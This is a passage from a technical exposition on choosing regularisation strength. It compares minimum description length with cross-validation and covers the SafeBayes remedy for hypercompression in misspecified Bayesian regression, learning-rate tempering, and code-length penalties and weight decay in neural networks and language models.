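Cross-validation over a grid becomes impossible when there are many regularisation strengths to tune. If each of 50 coefficients has its own strength, with 20 candidate values, the grid has about 10⁶⁵ combinations. Miyaguchi and Yamanishi use code length to tune all the strengths together.

The normaliser Z is usually too hard to compute, so the MDL-RS algorithm replaces it with an upper bound with a simple formula. The algorithm fits the model with the current weights, then updates the weights with the coefficients held fixed, and repeats. Each round lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged. If a coefficient is close to zero, its weight rises, which shrinks the coefficient further in the next round. For ridge penalties with known noise variance, the bound is exact up to a constant. In the four-example problem with σ² = 4, a starting weight of 3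 becomes 2.13, 1.98 and 1.96 in the first three rounds and approaches the best value, 1.95.

The experiment compared MDL-RS with ridge regression and the lasso, both tuned by cross-validation over 20 candidate penalty weights, on two synthetic and two real data sets. The synthetic data had 5 useful variables and 45 irrelevant ones. MDL-RS had lower test error than the cross-validated methods, and the gap was larger in small samples. But MDL-RS set a separate weight for each coefficient, while the cross-validated methods used one weight for all of them. The relevance vector machine, a Bayesian method that also sets separate weights, did about as well as MDL-RS. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using separate weights than for using code length to choose a single λ.

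A second test was to estimate which pairs of variables depend directly on each other, with up to 100 variables. At 100 variables there were 4,950 pairs, each with its own weight. Tuning these weights by code length gave a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution less than a fifth of that for a graphical lasso tuned by cross-validation or an information criterion.

MDL-RS needs one fit per round, however many weights there are. It can stop at a local minimum, so Miyaguchi and Yamanishi suggest trying several starting points. Their criterion also leaves out the bits needed to state the weights, which is a larger omission with 4,950 weights than with one.

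### Code length and cross-validation in recent work

Researchers in 2026 still use both kinds of score, often for practical reasons. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) sets ridge weights by either generalised cross-validation or restricted maximum likelihood, a variant of the marginal likelihood. Both scores can be computed by formula, without refitting the model.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) selects two shrinkage strengths by maximising the marginal likelihood over a grid. In two of its three models, one strength can vary between 0.15 and 0.3, with the other adjusted to match, while the marginal likelihood stays within a factor of ten of its maximum. The code length therefore stays within 3.3 bits of its minimum, so the data only weakly constrain the strength within this twofold range.

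In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) use prequential scores to choose among 15 combinations of learning rate and number of epochs when adapting language models to tasks with few examples, typically 150. The model predicts each new example before training on it, so a single run produces both the score and the final model, whereas K-fold cross-validation would need K further runs for each combination. They warn that the score cannot be compared directly with held-out error because it includes predictions from early in training, and they report all final results on separate test examples.

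## A regression in which code length tunes the strength badly

In the ridge examples so far, code length and leave-one-out cross-validation gave nearly the same weight. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed a linear regression in which code length gives a weight that is far too small. Cross-validation with log-loss also fails on this regression, but cross-validation with squared error works.

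### Data with points that are too easy

Each example has 50 input variables, all independent and standard normal. The label is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus Gaussian noise. Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs and compared two versions of the problem:

- In the right-model version, the noise has variance 1/40 for every example.
- In the wrong-model version, a fair coin toss determines the kind of example. Half of the examples have a label and inputs that are all exactly zero. The others follow the same formula as before, but their noise has variance 1/20.

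The average noise variance is 1/40 in both versions. The learner averages over 51 linear models, where model k uses the first k inputs and k runs from 0 to 50. Each model has the same noise variance for all examples, which is the only false assumption in the wrong-model version. The set still contains the true regression function. The best single model under both log-loss and squared error has the four true coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40.

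The learner weights each model by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. This is standard Bayesian averaging, and the corresponding code is the mixture code.

In the right-model version, standard Bayes had low squared error, identified the four relevant inputs and estimated its own error accurately. In the wrong-model version, its squared error was about three times that of the best model until about 100 examples. It favoured models with too many inputs, and its predictions were overconfident. It recovered with more data, but much more slowly with 100 candidate inputs than with 50.

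The zero points lie exactly on the true regression function, so they are not outliers. In a variant with polynomials, standard Bayes predicted well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed these points from the training data, so including noiseless examples of the correct function had made the fit worse.

### Hypercompression

At a zero point, every coefficient is multiplied by zero, so the coefficients don't affect the prediction. A model can therefore overfit the noisy points, have a small noise variance, and still predict the zero points almost perfectly. Many coefficient vectors overfit in this way, and their predictions differ at new noisy points. Their mixture therefore makes narrow predictions at zero and wide predictions elsewhere. This resembles the real pattern of noise, although no single model in the set can make such predictions.

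A rough calculation shows how such a mixture can have a shorter code than the best single model. Suppose every model in the mixture has a noise variance of 0.01. At noisy points, the mixture's average prediction has a mean squared error of 0.15, and the individual models' predictions vary around that average with variance 0.14. If the mixture is approximately Gaussian, its variance is 0.01 at zero points and 0.01 + 0.14 = 0.15 at noisy ones. A Gaussian prediction with variance v and squared error r has a log-loss of ½ ln(2πv) + r/(2v) nats, which can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

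| Prediction | Log-loss, zero points | Log-loss, noisy points | Average log-loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 | 0.025 |
| Mixture | −1.38 | 0.47 | −0.46 | 0.075 |
| Single model with the mixture's average coefficients | −1.38 | 6.12 | 2.37 | 0.075 |
| Single model drawn at random from the mixture | −1.38 | 13.12 | 5.87 | 0.145 |

The mixture has a lower log-loss than the best single model but three times the squared error. The models in the mixture are far worse than the best model by both measures. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The mixture of three classifiers beat its members in a similar way.

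Hypercompression is possible only if some mixture of models is closer to the truth, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, than any single model is. Linear regression does not rule this out, because averaging two Gaussian distributions with different means does not give a Gaussian. The set of distributions therefore does not contain all its mixtures, even though averaging two coefficient vectors gives another coefficient vector.

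A 1998 theorem by Barron guarantees that the mixture's total expected log-loss is never much higher than the best single model's, even when all the models are wrong. In this regression, the allowed excess grows only as log m. The theorem leaves open whether the mixture achieves this by putting most of its weight on models close to the best one or by combining bad models that compensate for each other.

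### A saving that should almost never happen

If the model and prior are right, a large saving over the true model is extremely unlikely. Draw a model h from the prior and then draw the data from h. For any K ≥ 0,

P(log-loss of the mixture ≤ log-loss of h − K) ≤ e^(−K)

with both log-losses summed over the data, in nats. To prove this, consider the ratio P_mix(data)/P(data | h). Its expected value under h is the sum of P(data | h) · P_mix(data)/P(data | h) over all possible data sets, which is at most the sum of P_mix(data), or 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 exceeds e^K with probability at most e^(−K).

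After about 90 examples in one run of the wrong-model experiment, the mixture had saved more than 30 nats (43 bits) over the best single model. If the model and prior were right, this would happen with probability below e^(−30), about one in ten trillion.

Grünwald and van Ommen could make this comparison because they wrote the simulation and so knew the best model, which an analyst with real data would not know. The analyst can instead plot the variance of the mixture's predictions against the inputs. If the variance changes sharply even though every model in the set has a constant variance, the set is probably misspecified. Comparing the mixture with the model that fits best in hindsight would not help, because an average over models can never give the data a higher probability than the best-fitting model does.

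Hypercompression also affects MDL's interpretation of code length as a measure of how much regularity the models capture, because the code captures a pattern in the noise that none of the models can express. Grünwald and van Ommen expect the same problem with NML codes, whose lengths are usually close to those of mixture codes. They suggest designing codes that cannot beat the best single model in expectation.

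### Why η is 1/λ

One remedy is to give the data less weight. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, and so weights each model in proportion to

π(h) · P(data | h)^η

As with the Gibbs posterior, the model with the largest weight minimises the log-loss plus 1/η times the model's code length, which is the MDL objective with λ = 1/η. The prior in this experiment gives each coefficient a variance equal to the noise variance σ², so the ridge weight is 1 in plain MDL and 1/η with a learning rate of η. For a fixed σ², the posterior is Gaussian, so its mean is also its peak and the average prediction equals the ridge prediction.

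The equality holds for the fitted coefficients but not for their uncertainty. In the earlier problem with four examples, η = 1/3 gives a ridge weight of 3 and a coefficient of 1.30. The tempered posterior gives this coefficient a variance of 0.130σ². Keeping the full likelihood and dividing the prior variance by three instead gives the same coefficient but a variance of 0.043σ².

The equality suggests that the learner could choose η by using empirical Bayes to find the λ that maximises the marginal likelihood. Grünwald and van Ommen tried this in a second experiment, a ridge regression that always used all 50 inputs. In the right-model version, empirical Bayes did best on every measure. In the wrong-model version, it regularised far too little and predicted very badly. Putting a prior on λ and averaging over its values gave essentially the same result.

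The marginal likelihood fails here because it measures the log-loss of the mixture. Under weak regularisation, the mixture retains many overfitted models, which together give the data a short code through hypercompression. The marginal likelihood therefore favours the values of λ that cause the problem.

### SafeBayes

Grünwald proposed the SafeBayes algorithm in 2012 to choose η without rewarding hypercompression. It predicts the labels one at a time, like a prequential code, but scores single models instead of their mixture:

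1. Choose a grid of learning rates. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values from 1 down to 1/256, each about 0.79 times the one before.
2. For each η and each example i, compute the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 examples.
3. Compute the log-loss on example i of every model in that posterior, and average these log-losses using the posterior weights.
4. Add up the averages over all examples, and choose the η with the smallest total.

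The only difference from the prequential mixture code is in step 3. The mixture code averages the models' probabilities and then takes the logarithm:

−ln [average of P(yᵢ | xᵢ, h)]

SafeBayes takes the logarithms first:

average of [−ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, h)]

In the calculation above, this changes the overfitted mixture's score from −0.46 to 5.87 nats per example. The best single model scores −0.43, so SafeBayes would select a learning rate that concentrates the posterior near that model.

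A second version of SafeBayes, called "in-model", scores the single model whose parameters are the posterior averages. Its score in the same calculation is 2.37 nats. If the noise variance is fixed, minimising log-loss is the same as minimising squared error, so this version chooses the ridge weight with the lowest one-step-ahead squared error. The procedure is close to leave-one-out cross-validation with squared loss, except that many of the predictions come from small training sets.

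Both versions did well in the wrong-model experiment and soon settled on four inputs. As expected, they needed about twice as many examples as in the right-model version to reach the same squared error, because half the examples carry almost no information about the coefficients. When the model was right, they did slightly worse than standard Bayes at averaging over the 51 models. In the right-model ridge experiment, they did better than standard Bayes, which fixes η at 1, because the prior allowed for much larger coefficients than the true ones.

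### What matters is the score

Cross-validation alone does not solve the problem. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose η by leave-one-out cross-validation with log-loss, the results were very bad, because the mixture's narrow predictions get a low log-loss on held-out zero points just as they do on training ones. Leave-one-out with squared loss gave a low squared error. Leave-one-out with either of the SafeBayes losses performed much like SafeBayes, so predicting the data in order, one step ahead, is not essential.

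Someone who wants only a low squared error can therefore use ridge regression tuned by cross-validation with squared loss. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that penalised error minimisation is "totally fine" when a single loss is the only concern. SafeBayes is more useful when the analyst also wants to know how large the errors will be. The version that averages log-losses estimated its own error reliably, while the in-model version overestimated it. Squared-loss cross-validation of η does not estimate the noise variance.

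If the goal is to predict well under log-loss or to compress the labels, standard Bayes with η = 1 remains a good choice. A receiver could decode the labels from the mixture's short code.

### How far the example generalises

All of this evidence comes from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen describe their wrong-model experiment as "evilly chosen". They did not prove that standard Bayes is inconsistent in this regression. It eventually recovers when the number of inputs is finite, and only the fact that recovery takes longer with more inputs suggests that it might never recover with infinitely many. Grünwald and Langford did prove inconsistency, but for a classification problem.

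The failure persisted with polynomial inputs and several other priors. It was smaller when the easy points had a little noise. One recommended prior worked well when half the points were easy, but failed when somewhat more than half were. Standard Bayes also did well when the noise variance was fixed considerably above its best value.

SafeBayes also has weaknesses. The η it chooses depends on the order of the examples, even when that order is arbitrary. It computes a new posterior for each example and each η, which is slow when the posterior has no simple formula. Grünwald's convergence proof requires the ratio between any two models' densities to be bounded, and Gaussian models with unbounded coefficients violate this condition. The proof also applies to an average of the posteriors from all sample sizes, not to the final posterior.

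A stronger prior cannot always replace a smaller η. In the original regression, a lasso prior with η = 1 did well. But *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2019) showed that the Bayesian lasso overfits when the inputs are sines and cosines, and so does the horseshoe, a prior that shrinks small coefficients strongly and large ones hardly at all. For both methods, the squared error at first rose as the sample grew. SafeBayes with a lasso prior did much better.

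The same paper's theory indicates how small η has to be. For a Gaussian model with a fixed variance, the condition behind the convergence guarantee holds if η is at most the model's noise variance divided by the true noise variance. In the 50-input regression, the noisy points have a true variance of 1/20 and the best model has a variance of 1/40. Fixing the model's variance at 1/40 therefore gives a limit of 1/2 for η, which corresponds to a λ of at least 2. The zero points do not lower the limit, because all the coefficient vectors give the same prediction there.

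De Heide and colleagues also tested the methods on two real data sets, using time and date to predict daily maximum temperatures in Seattle and nitrogen dioxide levels in London.

| Method | Seattle, mean squared error (°C²) | London, mean squared error (ppm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 6.53 | 1,169 |
| Bayesian lasso | 6.16 | 1,201 |
| SafeBayes lasso | 6.04 | 1,142 |

SafeBayes chose an η below one on both data sets. Its error was about 2% lower than the Bayesian lasso's in Seattle and 5% lower in London. These gains are much smaller than those in the simulations, and two data sets are too few to show how common the problem is.

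### Different ways to choose η

Other methods choose η for a different purpose, which is to make the posterior's uncertainty accurate. A 95% credible region should contain the best parameter values in about 95% of repeated samples, but a misspecified model can make the region much too small. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared SafeBayes with three methods aimed at uncertainty:

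- Holmes and Walker match the expected information gain from the data to the gain under a correct model.
- Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to that of a bootstrap, which refits the model to randomly reweighted data.
- Syring and Martin resample the data many times and adjust η until 95% of the resulting regions contain the original estimate.

In one test, a linear regression with four coefficients assumed constant noise, but the true noise depended on the first input. In the most severe case, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for the lowest 5% of that input's values, 0.1 for the middle 90% and 1 for the highest 5%.

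| Method | Average η, 100 examples | Coverage | Average η, 400 examples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

The choice of η greatly affected coverage but barely changed the estimates. The mean squared error of the coefficients was 0.07 for all four methods with 100 examples, and 0.02 with 400. With only four coefficients, even 100 examples easily outweigh the prior, so varying λ from about 0.4 to 1.9 hardly changes the fit. Wu and Martin left prediction to future work.

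Tuning η cannot repair every model. In a logistic regression with a badly wrong curve, all four methods had coverage below 30% at 400 examples. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that even when the estimates are centred correctly, a single learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty of all the parameters. Some diagnostics also provide no information about η. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the Gaussian linear model, a recently proposed check based on simulated data cannot distinguish one learning rate from another.

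### When tempering changes predictions

Tempering often makes little difference to predictions once there is enough data. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the predictions for all values of η in a fixed positive range become nearly identical as the sample grows. The result also covers misspecified models, but requires the posterior to concentrate around the best parameter values.

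Estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 shows why. With a flat prior, the predictive variance after m examples is 1 + 1/(ηm). For m = 1,000, it is 1.001 when η = 1 and 1.004 when η = 1/4. No realistic amount of validation data could distinguish these two predictions.

This is consistent with the regression with 50 inputs. With 100 examples, half of them at zero, the learner has about 50 informative examples for 50 coefficients, so the posterior is far from concentrated. McLatchie and colleagues also find that η can matter in small samples, but choosing it by cross-validated log-loss is unstable. In their small-sample simulations, the chosen η was usually either zero, so the data had no effect, or infinite, so the prior had no effect.

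Log-loss can also lead to too much regularisation. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) gives an example from a small ridge regression that left out a relevant input. The omission raised the residual variance from 1 to 2, but the model's noise variance stayed fixed at 1. Leave-one-out with log-loss gave an η that shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of examples. An η of 1/m makes λ equal to m and halves both remaining coefficients, however large the sample. This probably happened because a wide posterior widens the predictions, which compensates for the noise variance being too small. SafeBayes and leave-one-out with squared loss both gave values of η that settled near a constant.

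Ray and colleagues also prove that, for models with a fixed number of parameters, tempering does not change the posterior mean's large-sample distribution as long as η shrinks more slowly than 1/√m. In ridge regression, λ can therefore grow at any rate slower than √m without changing the accuracy of the coefficients in large samples. Ray and colleagues then fitted wage regressions to subsamples of a survey of 28,155 men. SafeBayes nearly always chose an η close to 1, even after they removed an important variable from the model. A misspecified model therefore does not always need a smaller learning rate.

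A learning rate above one sometimes gives better predictions. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) attributes this effect in Bayesian neural networks to underfitting, and proves that the effect requires it. When a model underfits, the prior has too much influence, and a λ below one corrects this.

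## Applying both methods to neural networks

Engineers already train most neural networks by minimising cross-entropy, which is log-loss, so they already have MDL's data term. The model term is harder because there is no agreed code for a network's weights, and the obvious one is far too long. Regularised ERM is easier to apply, because weight decay can serve as the penalty and a validation set can determine its strength. But the classical explanation of why a penalty lowers the error on new data gives no useful guarantee for networks this flexible.

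### A code for the weights that is longer than the data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a language model with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Its log-loss on new text was 3.57 nats, or 5.15 bits, per token. Encoding the training text at that rate takes 1.03 billion bits, and writing each weight as a 16-bit number takes another 4.8 billion, for a total of 5.83 billion. If there are 128,000 possible tokens, copying the text without a model takes 17 bits per token, or 3.4 billion bits. With this code, plain two-part MDL would therefore choose the direct copy over the network, although the network has clearly learned something about English.

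The (k/2) log₂ m formula hardly helps. It gives 4.1 billion bits for the weights, and its derivation assumes far more examples than parameters.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which in simple gradient descent has the same effect as the ridge penalty. Like that penalty, it leaves out the bits needed to state each weight to a fixed precision. Omitting these bits does not affect which weights are chosen, but they number in the billions for a large network, so the penalty does not show whether the network compresses its data.

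### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made the difficulty for ERM famous. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, and trained networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and their error on new images was about 90%, no better than guessing.

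The same architecture and training procedure can therefore reach zero training error whether the trained network's predictions are good or useless. A bound that depends only on which functions the network can represent must also hold when the predictions are useless, so it is too loose to explain why they are sometimes good.

Description length distinguishes a network that fits true labels from one that fits random labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, so listing their labels takes 50,000 · log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. Almost no set of random labels has a noticeably shorter description under any given code. A network that reproduces random labels exactly must therefore take about 166,000 bits to describe, while one that fits the true labels may take far fewer.

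Benign interpolation occurs when a model fits its training data perfectly and still predicts new data well. A prominent explanation is that training favours the simplest of the many networks that fit the data perfectly. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that this explanation has a gap. Classical theorems connect error on new data with the simplicity of a set of models, whereas the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of a single model, such as small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues find no theorem that connects those properties with generalisation.

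The Occam bound also relies on the smallness of a set. It gives a better guarantee to a classifier with a shorter codeword because only a few classifiers can have short codewords in a code chosen beforehand. If a trained network had a short codeword, the bound would explain why its training error is trustworthy, but not why training found a short network or why a short network that fits the data exists.

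The puzzle matters less for the largest language models. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that models are rarely trained on internet-scale text for more than one pass, so the gap between training loss and loss on new text is small. Overfitting returns when text runs short and engineers have to repeat it.

### Measuring the code length of a network

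The most direct method is to round the weights and compress the result. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes a current version, which maps each weight to one of a small number of values, compresses the list with a lossless compressor such as Brotli, and counts the bits in the output. The saving can be large when some values are much more common than others. If 90% of the weights are 0 and the rest are split evenly between 1 and −1, an ideal compressor needs about 0.57 bits per weight.

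A variational code assigns each weight a distribution instead of a single value. The model's length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this distribution to the prior. For a weight with mean μ and standard deviation s, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, it is

ln(τ/s) + (s² + μ²)/(2τ²) − ½ nats

With τ = 1 and μ = 0.5, a weight that has to be accurate to within 0.01 takes 6.1 bits to encode, while one that can vary by 0.5 takes 0.6 bits. Weight decay would penalise both weights equally, because its penalty depends only on μ.

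The "bits back" argument of Hinton and Van Camp (1993) explains why a vague weight takes few bits to describe, even though the sender has to transmit a particular value. The sender picks the value at random from the weight's distribution, using bits of some other message as the source of randomness. Once the receiver has decoded everything, it can reconstruct the distribution and recover those bits, so they don't count towards the weight's description length.

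A prequential code transmits no weights, because the receiver repeats the training. Blier and Ollivier applied such codes to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). Shaw, Cohan and colleagues write in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) that this work and later studies typically found prequential codes to compress better than variational ones. They add that variational penalties have not reliably improved generalisation.

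Kim and colleagues estimate that, with tuned regularisation, very large models trained on 200 million tokens approach a loss of 3.43 nats. As the data grow, the loss falls towards about 1.9 nats, and the excess over that limit shrinks roughly as the data size to the power −0.24. For such a curve, learning adds 0.24/0.76 times the excess at 200 million tokens to the length of a prequential code, or a little under 0.5 nats per token. That comes to about 140 million bits, compared with 4.8 billion for the 16-bit weights of the 300-million-weight model. The 140 million is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the calculation extends the curve far below the smallest data set they used and assumes a freshly tuned model at every size.

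In single-pass training, computing the prequential code length takes almost no extra computation, because it is the sum of the training losses. However, the code describes the text rather than the network, so its length cannot simply replace L(h) in the Occam bound.

### An MDL penalty on small recurrent networks

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) used code length as the penalty in training and compared it with an L1 penalty (absolute weights), an L2 penalty (squared weights) and no penalty. The networks were recurrent, so they read one symbol at a time and carried information forward. They had to predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. In one language, every string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. In others, brackets have to match.

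The code lists the network's units, their types and activation functions, and the connections between them. It encodes each weight as a fraction, with a sign bit and prefix codes for the numerator and denominator. With the whole-number code described earlier, the weight 0.1, or 1/10, takes 9 bits, while 0.02234, or 1117/50000, takes 53. An L2 penalty, by contrast, is about twenty times larger for 0.1 than for 0.02234. Abudy and colleagues argue that penalties on weight size let a network "smuggle" information into small weights with many digits.

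This code length is not a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent cannot minimise it, and the experiment used a genetic algorithm instead. The algorithm repeatedly picks two networks at random from a population, adds a randomly altered copy of the better one and discards the worse. Each run took up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores. The starting population included a "golden" network that already solved the task perfectly, so the experiment tested whether the search would keep a perfect solution under each penalty, not whether it could find one.

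The table gives the log-loss of the selected network on test strings, as a percentage above the lowest possible value.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a and b | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal runs of a, b and c | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One type of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two types of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested additions | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
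| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The value of −0.4 is possible because the test set leaves out long strings. The percentages understate the failures because Abudy and colleagues replaced zero probabilities with 10⁻¹⁰ before scoring. In 16 of the 18 runs without MDL, the selected network gave probability zero to a symbol that occurred, which would otherwise have made the log-loss infinite. With MDL this happened only for toy English. When they fixed the architecture and let the search change only the weights, MDL stayed within 0.8% of the optimum on every task, while L2 was 39% above it on toy English.

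MDL did not always keep the perfect network. For two types of bracket, it replaced the golden network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits that needed 9 more bits to encode the training data. With 500 training strings, this made the total 243 bits shorter, but the new network predicts slightly worse. The training and test losses suggest that the golden network would need somewhere between 5,000 and 15,000 strings to give the shorter total. As in the experiment with interval functions, λ = 1 can need many samples to reach the true model when the code for that model is inefficient.

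The comparison is also slightly unfair to L1 and L2, because their penalty weight was 1 in the gradient-descent runs and Abudy and colleagues report no tuning of it. For one type of bracket, the network selected under L1 fits the training data 56 bits better than the golden network, but the sum of its absolute weights is 25.6 instead of 7.0. With an L1 penalty weight above about 3, the golden network would have scored better. For toy English, however, tuning would not have helped. The networks selected under L1 and L2 had both a lower training loss and a smaller penalty than the golden network, so they score better at every penalty weight. The toy English result is therefore better evidence that the form of the penalty matters and not just its strength.

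A third experiment applied gradient descent to three of the tasks, starting from golden weights and leaving out MDL. L1 and L2 did worse than no penalty. On the task with one type of bracket, the final test loss was 5.0% above the optimum with L1, 4.4% with L2 and 1.0% with no penalty. Both penalties also raised the training loss. A penalty weight of 1 was evidently too heavy here, though it seemed too light in the genetic search. The same weight may have very different effects in the two programs, depending on whether each one sums or averages the loss.

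These experiments all used tiny networks, whose golden versions take fewer than 1,000 bits to encode. For the bracket languages, the test strings had at most 10 symbols, while training strings could have up to 200, so those tests did not measure generalisation to longer strings. The tests with equal runs did go about 1,000 repetitions beyond the longest training string. In earlier work, Lan and colleagues used an MDL objective to learn several such languages, but failed on the one with two types of bracket. Abudy and colleagues attribute that failure to the limits of the search.

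### A short transformer that training does not find

Shaw and colleagues looked for a description length that gradient descent can minimise and that suits transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They started from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A two-part code that measures models this way is at most a constant longer than any other two-part code, whatever the data. But no algorithm can compute this length exactly, and a finite transformer cannot run every program.

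They construct weights that make a transformer act as an interpreter, with the program stored in extra tokens placed before the input. Under a suitable prior, each bit of program then adds about one bit to the model length. Their theorem shows that as the number of layers and the input length increase, the shortest total description approaches the ideal one, up to a constant. This constant could be large compared with any real data set, so the theorem does not guarantee that a particular network will perform well.

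The practical version is a variational code whose prior has several narrow peaks that training can adjust. Weights close to a peak take few bits to encode, so the prior favours networks that reuse a few values. Weight decay corresponds to a single Gaussian prior, which has only one peak, and with such a prior each bit of program takes more than one bit to encode.

They tested this code on parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The 100,000 training strings had up to 20 digits and the test strings had 21 to 40. They also compiled a short parity algorithm into transformer weights by hand, to show what a good solution would look like.

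| Starting weights | Objective | Model, bits | Training labels, bits | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log-loss only | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational code | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Variational code | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Copying out the labels would take 100,000 bits. The hand-built transformer is over a hundred times shorter than that copy, and the one found by ordinary training is 28 times longer. The solution that generalises scores clearly better on the objective, but training from random weights does not find it, despite reaching 100% accuracy on the training strings.

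Changing the optimiser did not help. Plain stochastic gradient descent produced a model of 2.4 million bits that needed another 158,000 bits for the labels, more than if each label had been guessed by coin toss. To find the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a very small network to copy four binary digits. The best total from random weights was 337 bits, compared with 99 for a hand-built solution. The learned prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, so precise weights took many bits to encode. With the heaviest penalty they tried, the model shrank to 3 bits and its accuracy fell to 54%.

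Each of these experiments uses one small task, and Shaw et al. and Abudy et al. both supplied the short solution themselves. Together, the results suggest that a good code for networks is possible and that finding short networks is now the bigger obstacle.

### Tuned weight decay when data are scarce

Regularised ERM needs no code, so it works at much larger scale. Kim and colleagues asked how to train on a fixed 200 million tokens when computing power is unlimited. Engineers usually set the weight decay coefficient to 0.1, a default inherited from earlier language models. At that value, more passes over the text (epochs) or more weights eventually raised the loss on new text. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, the step size and the number of epochs together for each model size, until changing any one of them no longer helped.

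| Weights | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Best step size | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Best number of epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The best regularisation coefficient was up to 32 times the default. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levels off at 3.43 nats when extrapolated to infinitely large models, compared with 3.75 for the recipe without tuned regularisation. Without extrapolation, the tuned 1.4-billion-weight model did as well as the standard recipe would with about 2.1 times as much text.

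The best weight decay strength also depends on how the model will be used. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models lowered the loss further, and this ensemble worked best when each member was trained with about half the weight decay and twice the epochs. Each member then overfits more, but the averaging compensates. Weight decay did not help when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text.

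Later studies agree that scarce data call for a larger coefficient:

- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 257 million weights on 100 million tokens. Joint tuning lowered its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. At the default setting, a rival type of model that fills in masked words had seemed clearly better, with a loss of 3.60. It reached 3.48 with the larger weight decay, so most of its apparent advantage came from an untuned competitor.
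- Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, compared coefficients of 0.1 and 1.0. The larger one cut their measure of overfitting from repeated text by about 70%, but raised the loss when the model saw the text only once. With 250 million tokens, they predicted that it would pay off beyond about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At three times that budget, it lowered the loss by 0.13 nats.
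- Baron and colleagues searched for the best coefficient at 110 combinations of data size, model size and epochs, and fitted a formula to the results.

With U unique tokens, N weights and R epochs, the formula of Baron and colleagues is

best weight decay = 108 · U^(−0.870) · N^0.398 · R^0.660

Doubling the unique text nearly halves the coefficient, while doubling the number of epochs raises it by 58%. If the coefficient acted like a penalty weight in the averaged form of regularised ERM, it would shrink as 1/U with a fixed λ and as 1/√U with a λ of order √m. The fitted exponent is closer to the one a fixed λ would give.

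That comparison is loose, because weight decay in these systems is not really a penalty. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, shrinks the weights in a separate step from the one that lowers the loss. *Power Lines* (2025) describes the resulting weights as a moving average of recent updates. The product of step size and weight decay determines how far back the average reaches. In the table from Kim and colleagues, this product varies only between 0.0024 and 0.0048, although the weight decay coefficient varies fourfold. At the largest step size, the average therefore covers roughly 200 to 400 steps. A code also gives no reason for the factor R^0.660, because the length of a codeword depends on the network and not on how long it was trained.

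A weight decay coefficient also means little outside the training recipe it was chosen for. For 1.4 billion weights, 200 million tokens and eight epochs, the formula gives about 0.11, whereas Kim and colleagues found 3.2. The two groups used different optimisers, and that model size is outside the range used to fit the formula. When data are abundant, regularisation may not be the main purpose of weight decay. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), it helps large-scale training mostly by stabilising it and lowering the final loss.

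### Compression bounds for language models

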